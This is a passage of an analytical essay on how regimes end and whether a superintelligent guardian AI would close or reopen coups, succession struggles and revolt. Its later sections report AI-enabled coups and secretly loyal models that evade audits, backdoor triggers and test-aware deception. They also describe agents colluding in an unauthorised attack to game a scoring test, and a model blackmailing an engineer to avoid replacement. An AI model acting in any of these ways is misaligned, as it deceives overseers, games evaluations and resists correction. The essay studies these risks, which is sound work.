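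The yearly risk also differs between rulers and dynasties. Domestic opponents deposed about 2.1 European monarchs per 100 ruler-years. Insiders or rebels ended ten of the eleven major Chinese dynasties in about 1,900 years, or roughly 0.5 per 100 years. The comparison mixes two continents, but one would expect a lower rate for dynasties because a dynasty can lose several rulers before it loses the throne.

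If the nine smaller Chinese dynasties were included, insiders would account for 50% of the endings, revolts for 30% and foreigners for 20%. The foreign share would double because small dynasties in a divided China had dangerous neighbours.

### Differences between countries and periods

Djuve and colleagues published complete timelines for five countries. Adding up the main cause of each ending gives the following totals.

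| Country and start of timeline | Endings | Coups | Sitting leaders | Uprisings | Foreigners | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1784 | 41 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| China, 1722 | 18 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Serbia, 1730 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| France, 1768 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Russia, 1762 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 96 | 20 | 32 | 12 | 17 | 15 |

Foreigners ended 18% of these regimes, which is within the range estimated for the whole dataset. But they ended 41% of the regimes in Serbia, which lay between larger empires, and none in Russia, despite the invasions of 1812 and 1941. The five countries were chosen as illustrations and are not a fair sample of the world, but they show that a global average may describe few countries well.

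Unstable countries also have more influence on the total, because each new regime is another entry. Mexico has more endings than Serbia, France and Russia combined. In the full dataset, Bolivia, Mexico and Peru are only three of the 197 polities but have 129 regimes between them, over 6% of the total. Giving each of the five countries in the table equal weight would raise the foreign share only slightly, from 18% to 20%. The effect could be larger across the whole dataset if foreigners seldom conquered the countries with the most regimes.

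The causes also changed over time. Defeats in war ended the most regimes around the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War. Coups were common in the 1840s and 1850s, in the 1930s, and again in the 1960s and 1970s. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and were almost as common again by 2016. A count that begins in 1946 therefore includes the many coups of the 1960s and 1970s but leaves out most of the regimes that ended through defeat in war.

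The different kinds of ending also seem to have had different causes. Poor countries were more likely to lose a regime to an uprising, while coups were most likely where a government mixed democracy with autocracy. Weak economic growth made both more likely. Neither income nor a mixed form of government was a good predictor of defeat in war. This is some evidence that the categories describe real differences, even if the coders misclassified some cases.

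### Polities and coups missing from the data

The data probably leave out many conquests because some series begin after the conquest took place. The series for Benin begins in 1895, after France had conquered the kingdom of Dahomey, and Nigeria's begins in 1914, although Britain had conquered the Sokoto Caliphate in 1903. Smaller kingdoms elsewhere must have vanished in the same way, and many left few written records of how their earlier rulers fell.

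Poor records can also hide coups. Djuve and colleagues had a second person code six Latin American countries, most of which they expected to be difficult. The first coder had found 52 regimes. The second found the same end date and cause for 39 of them, and the same date but a different cause for five. The two coders therefore disagreed about the cause in 11% of the cases where they agreed on the date.

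The second coder missed two Bolivian coups from the 1930s that the first had found in only one source. One removed President Salamanca during the Chaco War, and the other overthrew President David Toro in 1937. If the record of coups in a fairly well-documented country can depend on one book, the data must be missing others in places with fewer historians. Missing coups would make the internal share too low and missing conquests would make it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

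Colonies also complicate the count, because conquest by a colonial power adds to the foreign share but the power's later departure may not. Djuve explains that the coding rules treat independence as a guided change if the colony already had a good deal of autonomy. The incumbents who guided these changes were often officials who answered to a government overseas. At least some of the changes therefore count as external endings under the definition used here, though local movements had often campaigned for independence for years.

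How colonial independence is classified could noticeably affect the total. If a fifth of all guided changes were transfers of power by a colonial government, reclassifying them would move seven percentage points from the internal share to the foreign share, which would then be 22% to 35%. Even at 35%, about two-thirds of endings would have come mainly from inside.

### When several causes acted together

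It is difficult to choose one cause for a regime's end when several processes worked together. On 29 October 1922, the king of Italy asked Benito Mussolini to form a government. The appointment was lawful, but it followed years of Fascist violence and the march on Rome. Djuve and colleagues doubt that the king would have made it without that threat, so they date the end of the old regime to that day. Historians might disagree about whether this was a change guided by the king or a coup by the Fascists.

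The Historical Regimes Data list every contributing cause as well as the main one. The two are often identical, but where they differ, each cause's share can depend heavily on which is counted. Suppose that 30 of 100 regimes fell mainly to coups and five mainly to uprisings, and that uprisings contributed to ten of the coups. Uprisings would have a 5% share if only main causes were counted and 15% if all causes were, while coups would have 30% either way. Shares based on all causes show how often each cause was involved, so they can add up to more than 100%.

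Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2019) published the data behind their article in *Replication_data_CPS*, so other researchers can recalculate the results. Comparing the two sets of shares would be especially useful for revolt, because protests often led someone other than the protesters to end the regime.

Djuve and Knutsen (2025), in *Citizen Action and Elite Responses*, studied regime changes made by incumbents in 173 countries between 1900 and 2019. Incumbents had a less than 2% chance of changing the regime in a given year if there had been no mass opposition movement the year before, and a 3% to 5% chance if there had been one. Nonviolent movements made changes towards democracy more likely. Violent movements tended to precede self-coups and other changes that did not lead to democracy, although this result was less robust.

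A ruler who fears a revolution may make concessions to prevent it. In Zambia, economic crisis and widespread protest led Kenneth Kaunda's ruling party to allow multi-party elections in 1991, which it lost. Unrest can also give a leader an excuse to take more power. Djuve and Knutsen cite President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, who carried out a self-coup in 1992 after a long economic slump and the rise of the Shining Path, an armed rebel group.

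If the link is causal, mass movements caused between a third and three-fifths of the guided changes that followed them. Suppose a quarter of all guided changes followed such a movement, and half of those would not have happened without it. Mass movements would then account for about another 4% of all endings, which would nearly double revolt's 5% share but still leave it well behind coups. The total internal share would not change, because both the leaders and the movements were inside the country.

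Definitions can also change how a case is classified. The Center for Systemic Peace excludes popular uprisings, social revolutions and rebel victories in civil wars from its list of coups. It also requires a coup to bring a substantial change in the previous government's policies. If one general ousted another and governed in the same way, Svolik would count the ousted general as a ruler removed by insiders, but the Center would not count the ouster as a coup.

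### What Seshat's records could add

Seshat, the databank that includes CrisisDB, also has a collection of records on how power passed from one ruler to the next. Seshat lists 3,093 of these transitions in 241 polities, including the Byzantine Empire, Mughal India and the ancient Sri Lankan kingdom of Anuradhapura. Each record has separate entries for eight features:

- the overturning of the previous ruler
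- his assassination
- conflict within the elite
- a military revolt
- a popular uprising
- a separatist rebellion
- an invasion from outside
- other outside interference

A single transition can have several features, so researchers would not have to choose between an invasion and a palace conflict that happened together. They could compare how often elites turned on a ruler with and without foreign interference. This would test the foreign-pressure view more directly than a tally that assigns one cause to each ending.

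The collection also includes ordinary successions, such as that of Charles IV of France, who followed his brother Philip V in 1322. Researchers can use a list of every transition to calculate what proportion of reigns ended peacefully. With the length of each reign, they could also calculate yearly risks for societies that the modern datasets leave out.

Seshat's overview lists the records but does not total the causes. As in CrisisDB, any total would depend on the entries marked "unknown". If 1,000 records showed 50 uprisings, 450 transitions without one and 500 unknown cases, the share with an uprising would be 10% among the known cases. A useful tally would report the full possible range, from 5% if none of the unknown cases had an uprising to 55% if all of them did.

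The unit of analysis is still the individual ruler. To learn how often these transitions ended a dynasty, researchers would have to combine the records with genealogies and check whether each new ruler came from the same family as the last.

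## The case that a guardian AI would close the internal pathways

No superintelligent AI has yet ruled as a guardian, so there is no record of how often such a regime falls from inside. The argument that it would not fall this way starts from human rulers' need for soldiers, officials, taxpayers and eventually an heir, none of which an AI might need.

### A world with one decision-maker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the singleton. Bostrom (2005) defines it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and it controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom (1998) had already explained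 in an online message that a singleton need not be one mind and could contain many independent ones. A machine singleton might be almost unnoticeable in daily life, because it could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave the rest alone. A guardian order would be a singleton of roughly this kind.

Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. Part of this is true by definition, because a singleton must be able to prevent internal threats, and a world government that its own generals could overthrow would not qualify. Svolik's "established" autocrats raise a similar difficulty. Whether an AI could acquire the power to prevent internal threats is a separate question.

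### Caplan on succession

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008; previewed on Econlib in 2005), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether a totalitarian world government could last. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, but the Soviet and Chinese systems softened after their leaders died. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and after Mao's, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan concluded that succession is the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts.

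He meant something different from a fight over the throne. Both communist parties stayed in power after these deaths, so Geddes and colleagues would say the regimes survived, but the new leaders wanted different things from the old ones. A guardian order could fail in the same way, by continuing to rule after it had stopped protecting anyone.

Caplan thought totalitarian states faced a dilemma. Future leaders who saw richer and freer countries might lose faith in the system, but a state that shut out the outside world would fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals and could isolate its future leaders safely. Caplan therefore saw movement towards world government as a great political danger, and anything that helped to solve the problem of succession as a great technological one. On Econlib he also quoted the chapter's suggestion that a regime might use genetic testing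 to exclude people with unwelcome political leanings. A guardian order would have no rivals, and its ruler would not need a successor.

### The lock-in argument

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove the problem of succession and most other internal dangers. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden and colleagues claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by AGI, and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. This would be a form of lock-in, in which an institution or set of values persists because nothing can dislodge it. They argue that this is feasible, but say much less about whether it is likely.

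To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.7 in a million. European monarchs under primogeniture, the safest group in Kokkonen and Sundell's data, were deposed at a rate of about 0.7 per 100 ruler-years. A guardian AI's yearly risk would have to be about ten thousand times lower than that.

| Part of the argument | Historical danger it would remove | Does it depend on solving alignment? |
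|---|---|---|
| Goals stored digitally, with error correction | Successors who reinterpret or abandon the founders' aims | No |
| Minds that do not age | Forced successions and impatient heirs | No |
| Enforcers copied from a verified original | Coups, and soldiers who refuse orders | Yes |
| Disputes referred to a preserved reference copy | Factional struggles over who decides | Yes |
| Automated labour and policing | Strikes, mutinies and revolts | Yes |

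Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. An unaligned AI could also have perfect backups and never age, but its builders would have no reason to expect it to protect them.

### Stored goals and a ruler that does not die

Constitutions and holy books preserve their authors' words, but later readers have to decide what the words mean in situations the authors never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind instead, such as an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted and could answer questions about new cases.

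A computer can protect such a mind from damage by keeping several copies and correcting each part to match the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, the chance that most copies are wrong there is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. The method works only if errors occur independently, so the institution would keep the copies far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all.

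An AI with backups would not die and leave its position vacant. Its supporters would have no reason to prepare for a succession struggle, and no heir would be tempted to remove it early. An attacker who destroyed one data centre would not change who ruled.

Freedom from ageing would probably not be enough to keep a ruler in power indefinitely. An episode description from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports Caplan's view that an immortal Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, disagreed, and Finnveden and colleagues cite his analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, because Stalin had made himself safe from his allies, unlike the average dictator. A lasting ruler would therefore also need enforcers who never turned on it.

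### Enforcers copied from one original

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that a state's essential supporters start or allow from rebellions that succeed despite them. To prevent the first kind, the institution would give every essential job, from commanding troops to producing energy, to AI systems that shared its goals. The builders would test one system thoroughly and then make as many copies as they needed.

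If the copies really shared the ruler's goals, they would have no motive for a coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general rebels because ruling is worth more to him than his present position. A copy that cared only about the institution's goals would value the two positions equally, so it would have no reason to accept even a small loss to stage a coup, however strong its forces were. The guardianship dilemma would disappear, and the ruler could build as large an army as it liked.

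Even identical copies could end up with different goals, because an AI has to learn about the world to do its job, and what it learns might change what it aims for. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. Copies with less experience could supervise those with more, and important decisions could require a majority vote among copies with slightly different backgrounds.

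The institution could settle a dispute over what the goals required by starting fresh copies of the preserved original, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. If their answers depended on the order, that would be a warning that something other than the original goals was influencing them. A very cautious institution could stop its systems from considering arguments that had this effect, or even halt technological progress so that new situations rarely arose.

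Human regimes have also needed someone to settle disputes, and the decision held only if the armed forces accepted it. In the arrangement that Finnveden and colleagues describe, builders would test every armed system for several things, including whether it accepts the reference copy's decisions.

### Strikes, mutinies and face recognition

Revolts have often succeeded because the government needed the people who were defying it, such as the soldiers who refused to shoot at crowds in Madagascar in 2025. A general strike can bring down a government even if no soldiers change sides, because it stops the flow of goods and taxes. If machines did the work and the policing, people's refusal to cooperate would not weaken the government much.

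People might still try to build weapons or a rival organisation. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could, if necessary, assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and at the slowest of those rates the annual cost would fall to about $20 trillion after 20 years. Finnveden and colleagues also think much less surveillance would probably be enough, provided that it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space without permission. They are most uncertain about whether a cyberattack could do worldwide damage to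 such a centralised system.

There is some early evidence that AI can suppress protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied purchases of face-recognition systems by local police in China. According to ScienceBlog, its data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police bought more of these systems after unrest, with the largest increase in the following quarter.

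The police bought the technology where they expected trouble, so the places with the most of it might also have had the most protest. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is beyond police control. Weather that normally encouraged unrest had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference, which suggests that the cause was police use of the technology and not the prefecture's general wealth or modernity.

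Police forces that bought more of the technology also hired fewer new staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small step towards a government that needs fewer people to carry out its orders. The demand for control also seems to have advanced the technology. Two years after their first contract with police in a place that had recently seen unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software products.

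Beraja and colleagues provide fair evidence that AI can make protest rarer, though they do not claim that it is the main reason for China's political stability. They studied local unrest under a government that stayed firmly in power, so their results do not show whether the technology could stop a mass uprising in the capital. Nor do the results show whether a government could do without loyal police, because human officers still controlled the systems.

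### What depends on alignment

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing goals and protecting a dominant institution from disasters and enemies. They are less sure that people can align AI or keep it aligned, though they think both are probably achievable with enough time and effort. Before they published, Holden Karnofsky had called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century, and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it (*Weak point in “most important century”*, Cold Takes). *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but many of its conclusions are still judgements about technology that does not exist.

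They give three reasons why lock-in would require only a relatively easy version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would need to align anything much smarter than a person. A dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors, so its own systems could be slow and expensive. And the AI's values would only have to be close to what the founders wanted.

A guardian order would lack the first of these advantages, because its ruler is superintelligent by definition. The third might also be weaker, because a guardian's small error about what it means to protect humanity might affect everyone, while an AI that only enforced a ban on certain weapons could be wrong about a few borderline cases without much harm.

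Alignment also has to be verified, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. Testers could put an AI through thousands of simulated crises, but a disloyal system might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the AI could find and remove any clues that revealed the test. That may work once trustworthy AI testers exist, but only humans and weaker AI would be available to test the first superintelligent system. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, though, that many weaker systems with more computing power might together check a slightly stronger one.

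Some triggers would be hard to test even then. A disloyal AI might behave well until someone showed it the factors of a particular enormous number, which it could easily check but testers could not find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever it meets an input that nobody could have simulated, and examining its internal computations for signs of hidden goals. They note that researchers at OpenAI had, with a lot of work, come to understand a small part of one neural network in great detail. AI might make it possible to do the same for a whole network, but they are very uncertain about this.

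If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to rule the world, not a return to ordinary human politics. They don't discuss whether its rule would be stable. It might last a long time, but it would not be a guardian order.

### Flaws that every copy shares

Copying an AI also copies its faults. Suppose that each of ten human commanders has a 5% chance of turning disloyal in a given year, independently of the others, and that a coup needs six of them. The chance that at least six turn in the same year is about three in a million. If ten AI commanders are copies of one original, and the original has a flaw with a 5% chance of appearing that year, all ten could turn at once, with a probability of 5%. They would not need to meet in secret or guess what the others would do, and many human plots fail at those steps.

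Taking a majority vote would not help, because every copy would vote the same way. Giving the copies different experiences would help detect changes since the copying, but not a fault they all had from the start. Systems designed by separate teams would be less likely to share a fault. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that AI systems with slightly different values might come into conflict, so this protection could bring back some of the disagreements that copying removes.

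Error correction has a similar limitation, because it preserves whatever the founders stored, including their mistakes. If the founders of a nineteenth-century republic had locked in their constitution, it might have kept women from voting forever, and every backup would have contained the same rule. Founders could reduce this risk by starting with an arrangement meant to last a few decades and making it more permanent as they became surer of their values. They could also allow only a few kinds of change, such as those made through democratic votes or moral reflection. But people could then try to capture whichever processes the founders had approved.

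### Whether such an order would be good

The arguments that a guardian order would be durable apply whether the order is good or bad. Bostrom notes that when a single state goes wrong, the damage is normally limited because other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people an example to follow. None of this could happen under a singleton, so if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too. Coups and revolts have also removed some terrible rulers, and a guardian order that closed those pathways would block even people with good reasons to rebel.

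Estimates of the chance of lasting totalitarianism are mostly guesswork, as their authors acknowledge. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Caplan also warned that people who turn to world government for protection from global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism. The same objection would apply to a guardian order, since it would be created for protection.

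Finnveden and colleagues accept that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but they think it might be worth making some things permanent, such as basic human rights. They also point out that an institution able to prevent revolutions could still let people change it by voting. In a democracy today, a leader who ignores an election result risks being disobeyed by soldiers and officials. An AI that had replaced those soldiers and officials wouldn't face that risk, so the vote would count only as long as the AI respected it.

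## The case that coups, succession and revolt would return in new forms

Somebody has to train a guardian AI, decide who may instruct it, and correct it if it goes wrong. Anyone who controlled this work might capture the order without fighting it. The lock-in argument relies on the guardian having the right goals and keeping them. If its builders are unsure that they got the goals right, they will want to keep a way to change them, and plotters could use that too.

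### Capturing the guardian

Someone plotting an ordinary coup needs officers who will follow him. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for human supporters, so that a handful of people, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses ordinary coups at the start of an interview about the paper, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

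They describe three main risk factors. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order. The leader of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses humans at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and use it to gather power until they can take over.

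Davidson and colleagues wrote about existing countries, but each danger could also arise in a guardian order. A guardian that obeyed one person would be a dictator's tool from the start. Exclusive access would matter most while the builders were setting up the order, when a small team might be the only people able to use the strongest system. A hidden loyalty could do its damage much later, since the guardian might protect people well for decades and still obey its secret master.

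Altering a guardian's training could also be easier than recruiting officers, because an engineer who can change the system alone doesn't have to persuade anyone. Suppose ten engineers have access to the training, and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to abuse it. If any of them can make a change alone, there is a 40% chance that at least one is willing. If three have to approve a change together, there is only about a 1% chance that at least three are willing. Joint approval would help much less if the plotter were the boss of all ten.

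An audit might find a hidden loyalty before the system took power. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI systems against tampering, distinguishes sabotage from subversion. Sabotage damages a system's abilities, so performance tests can usually reveal it. Subversion includes ideological bias, backdoors that make a system misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, and secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which describes the first test models built with a narrow secret loyalty, reports that audits without access to a model's inner workings could miss it. A guardian's builders could give auditors that access, which should improve their chances. But the loyalty would be designed to escape detection, perhaps by people who had helped to plan the audit.

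*AI Integrity* warns that tests for bias can easily become political, because people disagree about what counts as neutral. They would probably disagree at least as much about what it means to protect humanity, so one group could see another's correction of the guardian as a coup.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several outside groups. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

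Sharing access and using several suppliers both keep power divided, which is difficult in an order that by definition has no rival. Its builders could instead divide power within the order by letting systems from separate teams block one another. A plotter would then have to corrupt more than one system, but the risk of conflict between systems would return.

The strongest reply is that a guardian could refuse all further changes from people once it was in power. Engineers then couldn't corrupt a guardian that had the right goals, but they also couldn't repair one that had the wrong goals. Builders who are very confident in their work might accept that risk. Less confident builders would keep a way to make repairs and would have to guard it against capture for as long as the order lasted.

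A plotter who captured the guardian might also lose control of it. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that he would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and could not easily use other people to control it while it did so. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. The comment concedes that if the AI did hand him power, this would be some evidence that alignment was working. Like a Roman emperor who owed his throne to his guard, the plotter would depend on the force that installed him, but he would have no legions elsewhere to call on against it.

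### Copies that turn on the order

A guardian's copies could also act against it without a human plotter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Two of the researchers were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research.

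This is poor evidence that an aligned guardian would rebel. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but took part anyway, so they were not aligned in the way a guardian would have to be. They also don't seem to have been seeking power. Their main aim was to learn how an automated test was scored so they could cheat on it, and they generally tended to help their peers.

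The attack is better evidence about what would happen if alignment failed. The agents found one another and organised a joint attack within days, even though their developers had meant to keep them apart. If a guardian's copies shared a flaw, its builders could not count on the copies failing to coordinate. The copies might undermine the order without wanting power, merely by trying to score well on whatever measure their supervisors used.

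Investigators can also be wrong about why AI systems misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to understand the scoring. METR has called for companies to record such incidents and for independent researchers to examine the most serious ones, including how training produced the agents' motives. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. That is a personal judgement, but the builders of a guardian could not count on another warning.

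### A new version as the heir

A digital ruler can become outdated even though it does not age. If its builders replace it with a better version, the new version is in effect its heir.

AI systems already help to build their successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. This is the second-highest level on a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude did not reach the highest level, full autonomy, in any of the work Anthropic measured.

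Anthropic based the figure on its internal records. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that outsiders learn about automated AI research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. METR later examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the findings harder to check.

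AI's research abilities have also improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether a model can reproduce a published study from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. If such progress continues, the first guardian will probably come from a long line of AI systems, each of which helped build the next. A hidden flaw or loyalty could then have entered several versions earlier, before anyone considered giving the system lasting authority.

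Someone would have to certify that each new version had the right goals. People could do this only if they understood what they were approving, and they already rely on AI to watch other AI. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint reports that each week one monitoring system flagged about 100,000 records of their activity for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a human. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether human oversight is keeping pace with automated research.

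Outside inspectors, rather than its builders, could certify a new version. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. Such access would make it harder for one person in the company to choose the successor secretly. In a guardian order, though, the inspectors' verdict would count only if the systems that controlled the weapons accepted it.

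The old version might be the only system able to understand its successor, so it could act as judge. But if each version checks only the next one, small changes can add up. If each upgrade has a 99.9% chance of preserving the guardian's goals, the chance that they remain unaltered through 1,000 upgrades is about 37%. Comparing every new version with a preserved original should catch some of this drift, though the original may be too weak to judge a system that has been improved hundreds of times.

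An old version of an AI might also refuse to step down. Human heirs have often wanted to remove a ruler early, but builders can keep a new AI switched off until it is needed, so the danger comes more from the AI already in power. An AI that cares about achieving a goal has a reason to resist any successor that would not pursue it. But a well-aligned guardian would have strong reason to hand over power to a successor that shared its goal and was better at achieving it.

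AI systems have sometimes resisted replacement in tests. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which a fictional company planned to replace the model. The model learned from emails that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and in 84% of runs it tried to blackmail him, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test so that the model could only accept replacement or resort to blackmail, which makes the figure weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

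An upgrade could also split the order, recreating the old coordination problem. If the new version were installed in some data centres but rejected as unsafe in others, two guardians might each claim to be the legitimate one, with weapons and factories on both sides. A fixed procedure for deciding which version is in charge would help, provided both versions followed it.

The guardian might avoid all of this by refusing upgrades, since it would have no competitors to keep up with. Upgrading less often would also help. At the same 99.9% reliability per upgrade, its goals would have about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years if it upgraded once a decade, compared with 37% if it upgraded every year.

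But refusing upgrades would preserve every flaw in the first version. The guardian would have to deal with new weapons, diseases and political disputes with abilities that never improved, or else stop people from creating anything it could not handle. It might also fail after centuries with no tested replacement, leaving people like a court whose king had died without an heir. Developing and testing new versions continually but installing them rarely would be a compromise that kept a successor ready, but it would give considerable power to the people and systems doing the testing.

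### What people could still refuse

Past rulers needed their subjects, so they had to take some account of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people influence governments and economies partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because neither works without human labour and thought. The second influence may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

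Governments have relied on people for taxes, administration and military service. Even autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting investment in education helped both become democracies later. They contrast this with states funded largely by oil, which can be less attentive to their citizens. A government funded by AI profits could depend on its citizens even less.

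Human soldiers and police have a further reason to abandon a ruler who harms the communities they come from. Automated forces would have no ties to those communities, so people could lose revolution as a last resort, even under a government that started out well.

Strikes would lose most of their force too. Payments to workers have made up about 60% of the American economy for more than a century. As a crude illustration, if workers produce 60% of output and half of them strike, output falls by 30%. If machines do most of the work and people produce only 2%, the same strike reduces output by only 1%. If people also depend on the government for their income, it can put far more pressure on them than they can put on it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistributing the wealth AI creates, which seems an obvious remedy for unemployment, could increase this dependence.

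This argument applies better to the transition to a guardian order than to the order itself. In this account, companies and states hand over more and more decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. A guardian with no rival would not face this pressure and could leave some work and decisions to people even if it could do better. But people might lose most of their leverage before such an order began, and would then have little say in its design.

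Humans may not lose power as smoothly as the theory suggests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they combine uninterrupted AI progress with a gradual loss of human power. In the early years, people losing their jobs could still vote and strike, and soldiers would still be human. They might use that power to slow the process or set conditions for any later guardian.

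The main reply to people's loss of leverage over a guardian is that builders could design it to yield when people refuse to cooperate. It would then yield because it wanted to, even though it no longer needed their help. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues used a model called the off-switch game to show that an AI can have a reason to let people stop it if it is unsure what they want, because their refusal is evidence that it may have misjudged them.

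Suppose a guardian is considering a plan that is worth +10 to people if it is good and −20 if it is bad, while doing nothing is worth 0. The people it consults judge the plan correctly 80% of the time. The table shows the plan's average value if the guardian acts at once and if it lets people refuse.

| Guardian's confidence that the plan is good | Acts at once | Lets people refuse |
|---|---|---|
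| 70% | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 99% | +9.7 | +7.9 |

The guardian does better by asking people when it is 70% confident, but by ignoring them when it is 99% confident, because they are then more likely to be wrong than it is. A superintelligent guardian would often be very confident, and sometimes rightly, so uncertainty alone would not protect people's power to refuse. Its builders could instead require it always to yield, however sure it was, but they would then have to solve the alignment problem well enough to make that rule hold.

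They would also have to decide whose refusal counts. If any group could stop the guardian, people trying to build a biological weapon could stop it from interfering. If it yielded only to a majority of humanity, it could ignore a persecuted minority. People could be given different powers over different decisions, such as a veto over changes to their own rights but not over a ban on dangerous weapons. Disputes over who should have which powers could continue for as long as the order lasted.

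The power to refuse also does little to protect people if the guardian shapes what they think. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce much of people's news, entertainment and companionship, and warn that it could learn to exploit human weaknesses. A guardian that never suppressed a protest might still prevent protests by influencing what people wanted. Even a well-meaning guardian would find it hard to know whether people agreed with it because it was right or because it had persuaded them.

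Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules requiring human oversight of important decisions, laws that people can understand without help from AI, and research into AI delegates that would argue for individual people's interests. Most of these measures would sacrifice some efficiency, so companies and states would be tempted to evade them. A guardian without competitors should find it easier to keep them. But the proposals are meant to preserve human influence in general, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

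People could also keep physical control of something the guardian needed, such as its electricity supply. This would give them leverage that did not depend on its goodwill, at least until it found another source. But a small group that controlled the supply could blackmail everyone else, so this protection against a bad guardian would create another opportunity for a coup.

The table compares the three pathways. Builders would want to close the first two, but might leave the third open on purpose.

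| Pathway | What it needed historically | What would close it | What would leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
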